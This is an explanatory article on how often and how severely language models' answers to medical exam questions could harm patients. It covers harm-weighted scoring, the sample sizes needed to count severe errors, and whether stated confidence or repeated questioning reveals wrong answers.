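The 81.8% figure covers only wrong answers, and a doctor typing in a question doesn't know whether the answer will be wrong. The relevant figure for her is 18 out of 147, or about one answer in eight. The four errors that could have been severe or fatal make up 2.7% of all 147 answers, or about one in 37. With so few of them, the true rate on questions like these could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 7%. The 81.8% figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 59.7% to 94.8%, because it is based on only 22 errors.

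The harmful share of a model's errors can also rise when the model gets better. If GPT-4 had correctly answered the four questions on which its mistakes were mild, its accuracy would have risen to 87.8%. The number of harmful answers would have stayed at 18, but they would have made up 100% of its errors instead of 81.8%.

Neither percentage is a rate of injury. The chance that an answer injures someone is roughly

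P(wrong) × P(someone acts on it, if wrong) × P(injury, if someone acts on it)

Longwell and colleagues measured how often the answers were wrong and collected oncologists' opinions on how much harm the wrong answers could do. They did not measure how likely somebody was to follow the advice, because the raters had to assume that somebody did. In the cisplatin case, a person following the advice would have had to overlook a kidney result that oncologists specifically check before giving the drug.

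The 12.2% figure excludes any harm from bad advice in the explanations of correct answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, looked for such harm in ophthalmology. GPT-4 chose the right option on 82.5% of 120 practice questions. Three eye specialists each read its explanations for 50 of the questions, including both right and wrong answers, and saw possible harm in 36.7% of their ratings. For one question, GPT-4 picked the correct option but wrote that a surgeon should throw away a flap of cornea that comes loose during laser surgery. The exclusion probably matters less for the oncology questions, where the raters found no mistakes in the explanations for 123 of GPT-4's 125 correct answers.

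### Were these errors worse than a doctor's?

Longwell and colleagues didn't rate human candidates' wrong answers for harm, so their study can't show whether GPT-4's errors were unusually dangerous. Some wrong answers would be dangerous whoever gave them, because examiners ask about important decisions, such as which drug to give or whether to operate, and a wrong answer often means the wrong treatment for someone with cancer.

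Wrong options vary in how wrong they are, however. In its guide to writing medical questions, the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2003) points out that the incorrect options in one example are "not totally wrong", only less correct than the best one. Acting on such an answer may do a patient very little harm.

Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017), in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, rated the wrong options that students avoided as well as those they chose, which the oncology study could not do. Clinicians at the University of Otago in New Zealand judged all 344 wrong options in a pool of 43 questions. They considered 39% of the options not unsafe at all and 24% moderately or highly unsafe. The team then gave the questions to 330 fifth-year medical students, who produced 2,569 wrong answers. Only 6.9% of these were moderately or highly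 unsafe, so students who didn't know the right answer still mostly avoided the dangerous ones.

The published ratings don't show whether GPT-4 does the same. If most of the wrong options in its 22 questions were dangerous, a rate of 82% is about what random guessing would produce. If only a quarter were, as in New Zealand, GPT-4 had an alarming tendency to pick the dangerous ones. The students also had advantages over GPT-4, because they could answer "I do not know" and knew that they would fail if they confidently chose more than two of the more dangerous options.

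A human baseline is feasible. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) reports that as early as 1987, Webster and colleagues studied the dangerous options that candidates chose on a test from ABIM, the board that certifies US oncologists.

Where researchers have rated people and models side by side on questions that didn't come from examinations, they have found similar rates of harmful answers. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters called 63 of the experts' 111 incorrect answers (57%) and 16 of the chatbots' 32 (50%) potentially harmful or misleading. The chatbots were wrong much less often, but a similar share of their wrong answers was rated this way. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, which used 50 radiation oncology questions, a reviewer considered 16% of the model's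 answers and 13% of the clinicians' answers harmful, a difference well within chance.

The harm ratings are also less reliable than they look. Longwell and colleagues defend them by citing high agreement between their raters, but their kappa of 0.83 is for the explanations, and they report none for harm. Tweed's clinicians reached a kappa of only 0.29 when they judged how unsafe an option was, so another pair of oncologists might well have rated several of the 22 answers as more or less harmful. The ratings of the four severe errors are probably the most reliable, if the cisplatin case is typical of them.

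### The comparison with general medicine

Longwell and colleagues contrast their harm ratings with earlier research in general medicine, in which clinicians mostly thought that harm was unlikely. That research, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), used a different denominator.

Singhal and colleagues had two Google models, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, and a group of clinicians answer 140 questions that members of the public ask about their health. Other clinicians then rated every answer for harm without knowing who or what had written it. They saw potential for harm in 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 5.9% of Med-PaLM's and 5.7% of the clinicians'.

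These percentages are shares of all answers, whereas 81.8% is a share of wrong answers. The nearest equivalent for GPT-4 is 15.0%, which counts all 22 errors because even the mildest had some potential for harm. That figure is between those of the two Google models, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

GPT-4's errors in oncology may still have been harmful more often than Med-PaLM's. The raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, about three times as many as they considered harmful. So at most a third of those flawed answers could have been harmful, far below the rate for GPT-4's oncology errors. But a long answer to a member of the public can contain a small mistake and still give sound advice overall, while a wrong answer in an examination is a wrong decision. Also, only one person rated each answer, and Singhal and colleagues describe the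 ratings as subjective.

Longwell and colleagues conclude that using language models safely in oncology may require limiting them to low-risk tasks or providing intensive human oversight. This conclusion doesn't depend on the contrast with general medicine, because one potentially severe or fatal error in every 37 answers was reason enough not to let the 2023 version of GPT-4 choose treatments unsupervised.

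### Harm ratings for newer models

The most recent comparable ratings come from outside oncology. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) tested two generations of models on the 600 written questions of China's 2024 medical licensing examination, and two senior clinicians rated the wrong answers as high or low risk. They rated 50 of GPT-4o's 77 errors (64.9%) and 42 of GPT-5.2's 64 errors (65.6%) as high risk. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, a year and a half after GPT-4o, but its errors were no less likely to be rated high risk.

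High-risk errors fell slightly as a share of all the questions, from 8.3% to 7.0%. The best result was DeepSeek-V3.2's on the 2025 examination, where the clinicians rated 15 of its 32 errors high-risk, nearly half of its errors but only 2.5% of the questions.

The clinicians agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.925), but their rules were broad. They counted any diagnostic error as high-risk, along with any error about a child, a pregnant woman or an elderly patient. A trivial mistake about an 80-year-old would therefore count the same as recommending cisplatin for a patient with failing kidneys. Rules like these make raters more consistent without making them better at predicting injury.

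### What a second attempt can fix

GPT-4 corrected 12 of its errors on its second attempt, which at first seems encouraging because it suggests the model was close to the right answer on more than half of the questions it missed.

Some of the improvement comes from elimination. Once a wrong option is ruled out, three or four remain, and guessing among them would get six or seven of the 22 right. GPT-4 did better than that. The team had also tried rewording its prompts, which should have fixed a few errors if they came from randomness in the model's choice of words, but it fixed none. The extra improvement probably came from the offer of a second attempt, which was made only after a wrong answer and so hinted that the answer was wrong.

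A doctor with a real patient has no answer key, so she can't give the model that hint. She could ask for a second attempt every time, but then the model could also change any of its 125 correct answers. If it got just 12 of those wrong the second time, fewer than one in ten, the whole gain would be canceled. If the two attempts disagreed, she would know that one was wrong, but not which.

*Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* reports a fairer test, in which researchers asked "Are you sure?" after each of 40 questions was answered and scored only the final reply. A model therefore lost a mark whenever it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 scored 75%.

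## Why can two models with similar accuracy differ in the harm they could do?

GPT-4's 22 errors in oncology ranged from mild to potentially fatal, but each one lowered its accuracy by the same 0.7 percentage points. Another model could make as many errors or more and still be safer if its errors were milder or concerned situations that doctors rarely see.

### The arithmetic

The formula for accuracy is

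accuracy = 1 − (1/n) × Σe

where n is the number of questions, e is 1 for a question the model gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, and Σ means adding up over all the questions. Harm-weighted scoring adds two more quantities:

expected harm = Σ(w × e × s)

Here w is the share of real cases that resemble the question, so the values of w add up to 1, and s is the severity of the error on whatever scale the raters use. The result is the average harm per case if someone acted on every answer.

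If every w is 1/n and every s is 1, expected harm equals the error rate. Accuracy is therefore a harm-weighted score in which all situations are equally common and all errors equally bad.

In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, and a minor error has a severity of 1 and a severe error a severity of 10.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92 | 88 |
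| Minor errors | 3 | 11 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 1 |
| Expected harm, all cases equally common | (3 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 0.53 | (11 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 0.21 |

Model A is four points more accurate than Model B but would do two and a half times as much harm if a severe error counts ten times as much as a minor one. The models tie if a severe error counts twice as much, and B is safer at any higher ratio.

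### Do real errors differ in severity?

Gulen, Gözden and colleagues (2026), in *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, scored errors this way for 50 patients in a Turkish intensive care unit. The task was to explain disturbances in the acidity of a patient's blood. The cause can be in the lungs, the metabolism or both, and two simultaneous disorders can partly cancel each other out. The team decided in advance that mistaking such a mixed disorder for a normal result was the worst error.

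The unit's doctors got 41 cases right (82%) and GPT-4o got 36 (72%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But the average harm score was 0.064 for the doctors and 0.184 for GPT-4o, and that difference was significant. GPT-4o made about one and a half times as many errors as the doctors, and the average harm score of its errors was nearly twice as high.

The doctors mostly erred on the side of caution. They diagnosed a mixed disorder in seven patients who didn't have one, and missed only one of the 24 who did. GPT-4o missed nine and called four of them normal, which the doctors never did. Still, 50 patients are too few to show that the two were equally accurate. The team calculated that its study had only a 22% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as the one it saw, so GPT-4o may well have been both less accurate and more dangerous.

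Equal error rates are easier to find when more models are compared. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 general-knowledge questions and graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. Towards the top of the scale, however, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral, so DeepSeek's serious errors were more likely than Ministral's to be very serious.

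Other language models did most of the grading, and the ranking of the 21 models by this measure changed almost completely when Wang merged the nine grades into five. The study is better evidence that models with equal error rates can make errors of different severity than that DeepSeek is the more dangerous of the two.

### How medical studies grade the errors

Wang and colleagues found no such reversal when clinicians classified models' errors on China's medical licensing examination as high or low risk.

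| Model | Examination | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Low-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2024 | 92.0% | 31 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 | 91.0% | 32 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2024 | 89.3% | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 87.2% | 50 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 94.7% | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 89.3% | 38 | 26 |

On each examination, less accurate models made more high-risk errors and at least as many low-risk ones, so no choice of severity weights could change the models' ranking. Weights can change the ranking only when one model makes more severe errors and the other makes more minor ones, as in the invented example.

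The clinicians also classified the errors by cause. On the 2024 examination, wrong or missing knowledge caused between 48% and 68% of errors, depending on the model, and faulty reasoning caused most of the rest. But a gap in knowledge can be trivial or fatal, so knowing the cause of an error is not enough to judge its potential harm. Wang and colleagues report causes and risks separately, so readers cannot tell whether the reasoning errors were more dangerous than the gaps in knowledge.

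In ophthalmology, Chen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was far less accurate than GPT-4 (49.2% against 82.5%). Yet there was no statistically significant difference in how often the eye specialists saw possible harm in the two models' explanations (44.0% of ratings for Gemini and 36.7% for GPT-4).

Unlike the Chinese clinicians, the specialists also rated correct answers, and they recorded possible harm only as present or absent, so an error that might cause brief discomfort counted the same as one that could blind the patient. GPT-4 made the second kind of error when it mistook an infection inside the eye after surgery for ordinary inflammation and recommended injecting a steroid instead of antibiotics.

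The specialists also found important content missing more often from GPT-4's explanations (42.7% of ratings) than from Gemini's (30.0%). In one explanation, a model correctly told a patient with damage to the central retina to check their vision at home with a printed grid, but didn't mention the nutritional supplement that an ophthalmologist would recommend.

However, the study's definition of missing content applies only when the model has chosen the right option, and GPT-4 did so much more often. If the specialists followed the definition and the 50 questions they reviewed were typical of all 120, about 52% of GPT-4's correct answers and 61% of Gemini's were missing something. Gemini's apparent advantage may therefore come entirely from how the team counted missing content.

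### Common cases, rare cases and weak topics

An examination gives every question the same weight, however often the situation arises in practice. The set that Longwell and colleagues used had 15 questions on breast cancer, one of the most common cancers, and 14 in a category for general questions and rarer tumours. Examiners have good reason to include rare conditions, because doctors must recognise them when they occur. ABIM considers frequency when it divides an examination among topics, but within a topic a question about an everyday decision still earns the same mark as one about a decision an oncologist makes once a year.

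Changing the mix of cases can reverse the result of the invented example again. Suppose that model B's one severe error concerns a situation that makes up 10% of a clinic's cases, while each of model A's five concerns a situation that makes up 0.5%. Each minor error concerns a situation that makes up 1%. Expected harm is then

- model A: 3 × 0.01 × 1 + 5 × 0.005 × 10 = 0.28
- model B: 11 × 0.01 × 1 + 1 × 0.10 × 10 = 1.11

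Model A is now much safer in this clinic, although it made five times as many severe errors on the test.

The right values of w are hard to find. Cancer statistics would give the frequency of each disease, but doctors probably consult a model more often about puzzling patients than about routine ones. A record of the questions doctors ask would be a better guide, and it would differ between a general hospital and a specialist centre.

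An average can also hide a weak topic. GPT-5 got 7.2% of the TXIT wrong overall but 25% of the gynaecology questions, so a doctor who treats only gynaecological cancers could expect more than three times the overall error rate. For GPT-4's explanations in ophthalmology, the share of ratings with possible harm ranged from zero for the retina to 73.3% for glaucoma. These two figures are rough because each topic had only five questions, but both are far from the overall 36.7%.

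The gap between two models can vary across parts of the same examination. On the 2025 Chinese examination, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored five points higher than GPT-5.2 overall. Its lead was 11 points in the part that covers the heart, urinary system, bones and hormones, but only one point in the part that covers women's health, children and the nervous system. A cardiologist would have much more reason than a paediatrician to care which model they used.

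### Why severe errors are hard to count

A model that makes no severe errors on a test may still make them in practice. If its true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that makes severe errors in 1% of its answers therefore has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making none on a 300-question test.

This calculation generalizes to the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies, on regulators' advice, apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. For a test of 147 questions with no severe errors, the limit is 2%. A model would have to answer 3,000 questions without a severe error to lower the limit to one in 1,000.

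Even that assumes the raters would have noticed every severe error. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Comparing two models takes more questions still. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for the number needed per group:

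n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates to be told apart are p₁ and p₂. The usual value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the usual value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Four of GPT-4's 147 answers were severe errors, a rate of 2.7%. To distinguish that from a rate half as high, 1.35%, the calculation is

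n = 7.85 × (0.0263 + 0.0133) / 0.000182 ≈ 1,700

Each model would have to answer about 1,700 questions, nearly 12 times as many as GPT-4 did. The testers could then expect about 46 severe errors from one model and 23 from the other.

This figure is for independent samples, in which each model gets different questions. Giving both models the same questions can reduce it if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the most favourable case, where the safer model makes severe errors only on questions that the other model also gets severely wrong, nearly 600 questions would be enough.

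Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the sample size needed to detect it. Detecting a severe-error rate a quarter lower than GPT-4's, rather than half as high, would take about 7,900 questions per model. Safer models are also harder to compare, since telling a rate of 1.35% from one half as high takes about 3,450 questions per model, twice as many as the same comparison at GPT-4's rate.

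Minor errors are more common than severe ones, so it would be convenient to estimate the number of severe errors from them. Wang tried this with the general-knowledge questions, using errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but 17 of the 21 models made more than one and a half times as many severe errors as predicted. Relying on the predictions would usually have made a model seem safer than it was.

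High scores make the problem worse because they leave few errors to examine. DeepSeek V4 scored 99.8% on the 1,053 Chinese radiotherapy questions, which means it got two wrong. On the 2025 licensing examination, DeepSeek-V3.2 made so few errors that the confidence interval for the share of those errors that were high-risk runs from about 30% to 64%. For GPT-5.2, which made twice as many errors, the interval runs from 47% to 71%. Testers could get more errors by setting harder questions, but these would probably resemble ordinary practice even less.

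### Who chooses the weights?

Harm-weighted scoring requires someone to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error, and there is no agreed answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tests how well models judge urgency in Nigerian primary care, uses weights of 1, 2 and 4, with the highest for the most urgent patients.

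*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of programs that write up medical consultations, weights errors on two scales. Doctors first rate each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The linear scale uses these ratings as weights. The exponential scale gives a weight of 4.67 to a negligible error, rated 2, and 51.9 to an error that delays a diagnosis or affects treatment, rated 4. If the minor and severe errors in the invented example had these two ratings, models A and B would tie at 26 points on the linear scale, but A would have 274 points and B 103 on the exponential scale.

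The ratings are uncertain too. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* borrowed its severity scale from a US government system for recording harm to patients during care. Doctors using that system often disagree about severity, even though they know far more about what happened than they could learn from a test question. A developer could also try several sets of severity weights and publish the one that makes its model look best.

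These are good reasons to distrust a single harm score, but accuracy also reflects a choice of weights. It counts every error equally, which few oncologists would choose to do.

Naqvi and colleagues explain that the usual statistical settings, a 5% significance level and 80% power, also reflect a judgment that a false alarm is about four times as serious as missing a real difference. That judgment is questionable when the difference is in severe errors. Setting both risks at 5% would raise the number of questions needed per model from 1,700 to about 2,800.

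Researchers can make the choice of weights less arbitrary by fixing them before they see the results, as Gulen and colleagues did, and by checking whether other reasonable weights give the same ranking. They should also publish the number of errors of each kind, because a weighted total, like accuracy, can hide a failure.

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) created 500 fictional patients with lung cancer, each with a proposed treatment, and asked models whether the evidence supported it. For 60 of the patients, the drug suited the tumour, but the patient was so frail or had already had so much treatment that an oncologist needed to review the plan. GPT-4o, working through a checklist, identified none of these 60 cases as needing review. It approved 31 of the treatments and rejected the other 29 as unsupported. A rule-based program the team wrote for the task classified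 56 of the 60 correctly.

Yet the safety scores were close, at 90.1 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 92.4 for the program. The part of the score specific to these patients carried only 5% of the weight, and it counted anything except outright approval as a success. On that part, GPT-4o lost only 2.6 points for the 31 approvals and none for rejecting 29 treatments that might have helped. Ashrafi and colleagues found that raising or lowering each weight by 0.05 did not change the systems' ranking, but that part of the score would not have penalised the rejections under any weights.

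## Can a reader tell from the explanation or stated confidence that an answer is wrong?

An error does less harm if the reader notices it, but explanations, stated confidence and repeated questioning don't reliably reveal errors. An explanation may contain an obvious mistake, but models usually explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Models from 2023 reported high confidence in almost everything, though some newer ones give more realistic figures. Asking again exposes errors that change between attempts, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

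### Explanations

When Bertschmann and colleagues tested three models on radiation and cancer biology in 2023, most of the wrong answers came with detailed, plausible explanations. The team judged plausibility by reading the replies and did not score it. They had entered only the questions and their options, but the models explained their answers anyway. GPT-4 wrote 183 words per answer on average and discussed every option for 57% of the questions. In a study by Longwell and colleagues, the oncologists who graded GPT-4's explanations thought it understood the ideas behind 13 of the 22 questions it missed.

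An answer can be right even when its explanation contains a mistake. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on the MIR, Spain's entrance examination for specialist training. On 108 of the questions, each model had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and another language model compared these reasons with physicians' published commentaries. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of the correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

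In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease has developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma, a Google model with medical training, correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause. But it rejected pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing, though it is a classic cause. No physician checked the grading, and the grading model marked some sound reasons as unsound, so the true rates of unsound reasoning are probably lower.

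Asking a model to explain its answers can make them less accurate. Gemma-3-27B, the general-purpose model on which Google built MedGemma, got 77% of the 108 questions right when it only had to name an option and 62% when it had to explain each answer. The other three models' scores fell by four or five points.

A model can also report a recommendation correctly but make it sound firmer than it is. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026) describes this in GPT-5's answers about four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. The content of the answers followed the guidelines closely for both strong and weak recommendations. GPT-5's tone reflected the evidence better when the prompt told it to match its wording to the strength of each recommendation, but few users would think to include that instruction.

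### Confidence and consistency on 2,044 oncology questions

Rydzewski and colleagues tested stated confidence and repetition together in *Comparative Evaluation of LLMs in Clinical Oncology* (2024). They gave 2,044 questions from seven years of the TXIT to LLaMA, PaLM 2, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking each question three times. They also had the model rate its confidence in every answer from 1 (a random guess) to 4 (maximum confidence).

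GPT-4 got 68.7% of the questions right. The weakest model got 25.6%, about the same as guessing, according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site written by physicians. Rydzewski and colleagues had trainees' results for the 2013 and 2014 examinations, and GPT-4 was the only model to score above the 50th percentile of trainees, reaching the 69th on one examination and the 89th on the other.

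All five models, including the one that did no better than chance, rated their confidence at 3 or 4 in more than 94% of their responses. GPT-4 answered incorrectly about 31% of the time but rated its confidence below 3 less than 6% of the time. Even if all of those low ratings had been for wrong answers, at least four out of five of its errors would still have had a rating of 3 or 4.

The team then combined confidence with consistency across the three repetitions to pick out the more reliable answers. In the resulting groups of questions, Claude-v1 was 81.7% accurate and GPT-4 81.1%. GPT-4's error rate fell from 31%, but 19% of its answers that looked safest were still wrong, and the team reports that some errors were consistent.

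Such a filter is also less useful if it leaves few questions. Neither the abstract nor the 2 Minute Medicine summary gives the share it left, but the accuracy figures set a maximum. If GPT-4 was 81.1% accurate within the group and 68.7% accurate overall, the group contained at most 85% of the questions (68.7/81.1). That maximum assumes GPT-4 got every excluded question wrong. If it got half of them right, the group contained about 60% of the questions, and a doctor using the filter would have had no usable answer to the other 40%.

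Rydzewski and colleagues also tested the models on 50 new questions that could not have been in their training data, and the pattern of results was similar. Newer models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did better. On the main set, the models did worst on breast and gynaecological cancers. GPT-5 was still weak in gynaecology in 2025, so the subject of a question may be a more useful warning of a wrong answer than the model's own confidence rating.

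### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gives the condition for perfect calibration on clinical multiple-choice questions, which in words is

P(answer is right, given a stated confidence of p) = p

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

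Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It states 70% confidence in the other 40, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The calibration error is

0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.09

or nine percentage points, all of it from overconfidence in the first group.

Stated confidence can help a reader find wrong answers only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Even a well-calibrated model can fail to meet this condition. If a model is right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance,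 and 1 is perfect.

Older models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models on 655 licensing examination questions from five specialties, none of them oncology, and on two rewordings of each question. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Four of the models, including GPT-3.5, gave slightly higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones.

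The worst errors were no easier to spot in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), a study of how models explain radiology to patients. The models presented 88.4% of the errors in the most serious category with high confidence (61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok).

A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than the confidence it states. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option, which chatbot users normally don't see. These probabilities were far too high, averaging 99% for Gemma-3-27B, which got 76% of 1,552 questions right. But they ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for the three larger models. Medical training made MedGemma less overconfident than Gemma, but it also made the model 2.3 points less accurate and didn't improve the ranking,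 so MedGemma's probabilities were no better for finding its errors.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models, called reasoning models, work through a problem in steps before they answer. Calibration results for them seem to come only from outside oncology. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, used 702 orthopaedic questions and asked the models for their confidence on 400 of them. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, used 2,000 undergraduate medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The table includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, for comparison.

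| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | GPT-4 | 69.7% | 0.21 |
| Orthopaedics | o3 (OpenAI) | 93.6% | 0.18 |
| General medicine | GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.13 |
| General medicine | Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.09 |
| General medicine | GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.06 |
| General medicine | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.06 |

Claude Opus 4 had the lowest calibration error in orthopaedics, at 0.02. Newer models are clearly better on the whole, but the most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated. Calibration also varied by subject. Boie and colleagues found an average error of 0.04 for skin questions and 0.14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

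Most of o3's 18-point error probably came from stating too little confidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, and o3 was right 93.6% of the time, so if the 400 questions were typical of the full set, it could have overstated its chances by no more than 6.4 points on average. Its users would have had needless warnings about correct answers, and people tend to stop heeding such warnings.

GPT-5 got 92 of 117 questions right on a Polish specialist examination in diabetology and gave an average confidence of 5 out of 5, according to *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5* (2026). It must therefore have given every answer the top rating, including the 25 that were wrong. The five-point scale may be partly responsible, since it leaves less room to express doubt than a percentage.

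On the Polish examination in child and adolescent psychiatry, GPT-5's confidence was significantly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results* (2025) suggests that users could treat confidence as a measure of accuracy. But the published test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.58, and at least five of the 23 wrong answers had the top confidence rating. In obstetrics and gynaecology, *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) found no significant link between confidence and correctness, but Gemini made only four errors, too few to establish whether a link exists.

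### How much confidence is enough?

The MIR gives three points for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. If a is the reward for being right and b the penalty for being wrong, a candidate gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is greater than

b / (a + b)

On the MIR, Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, answering a question is better on average than leaving it blank if the chance of being right is above 1/4. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four models on the exam. Even among the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, the models got between 30% and 45% right, so leaving those questions blank would usually have lowered their scores.

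The same reasoning gives a very different threshold in a clinic. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 9/10, and it would be higher for a treatment whose side effects can kill. A doctor could apply the 9/10 threshold only if answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time.

### Asking the same question again

Bertschmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 in five rounds. Its total stayed between 269 and 274 out of 335, but many of its answers changed. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the total rose from 269 to 270 while 32 answers changed. Twelve went from wrong to right, 11 from right to wrong, and nine from one wrong option to another. Over all five rounds, GPT-4 answered 79% of the questions the same way every time, and GPT-3.5 did so for 61%.

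Llama-2 was the most consistent of the three models and the least accurate. It gave the same answer all five times on 273 questions, but in its lowest-scoring run it answered only 171 questions correctly. At least 102 of the 273 repeated answers were therefore wrong, so a reader who trusted an answer because Llama-2 repeated it would have been misled on more than a third of those questions.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals an error only when the error is partly random. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time and the same wrong option the other 40%, five independent answers will all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), so a user who asks five times will usually see a disagreement. But if the model has learned something false and picks the wrong option 98% of the time, all five answers will be that wrong option about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and the user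 will probably feel reassured.

A model may also give the same answer twice because of its settings. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's choice of words, and Diniz and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could. Gemma 3 27B then gave the same answer both times to all 75 questions that the team repeated, but it had the worst calibration in the study, with a calibration error of 0.35. The highly accurate o3, which didn't allow that setting, changed 5.6% of its answers.

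For reasoning models, agreement across repeated attempts may be a better sign that an answer is right than the probability the model assigns to it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared several measures of confidence on questions about images, mostly outside medicine. The probability a model assigned to its answer was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 tests without reasoning, but agreement across repeated attempts was best in 13 of 16 tests with reasoning.

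Agreement across repeated attempts is the best available measure of a model's confidence, but it can still be too optimistic. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used it to measure the confidence of models including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. On clinical problems that the models often got wrong, their answers agreed across attempts far more often than their accuracy justified.

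### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same errors. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4's expert setting gave the same answer to 694 of their 1,053 Chinese radiotherapy questions, and all 694 answers were right. On the other 359 questions, DeepSeek was right 357 times and GPT-5.4 twice. Someone using GPT-5.4 who treated every disagreement as a warning would have caught all 357 of its errors with only two false alarms, while a DeepSeek user would have had 357 false alarms to catch two errors.

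The check worked so well for GPT-5.4 because DeepSeek got almost everything right, so the user could have just asked DeepSeek. Agreement means less when both models make mistakes, because they may make the same ones. In the orthopaedic study, 61% of the models' wrong answers matched the wrong option that human users of the question bank chose most often, so a doctor checking such an answer might find it tempting too. All five products that Kadoya and colleagues tested in Japan accepted the same false statement about breath-holding during radiotherapy, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

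## How far does a score depend on the wording, date and country of the test?

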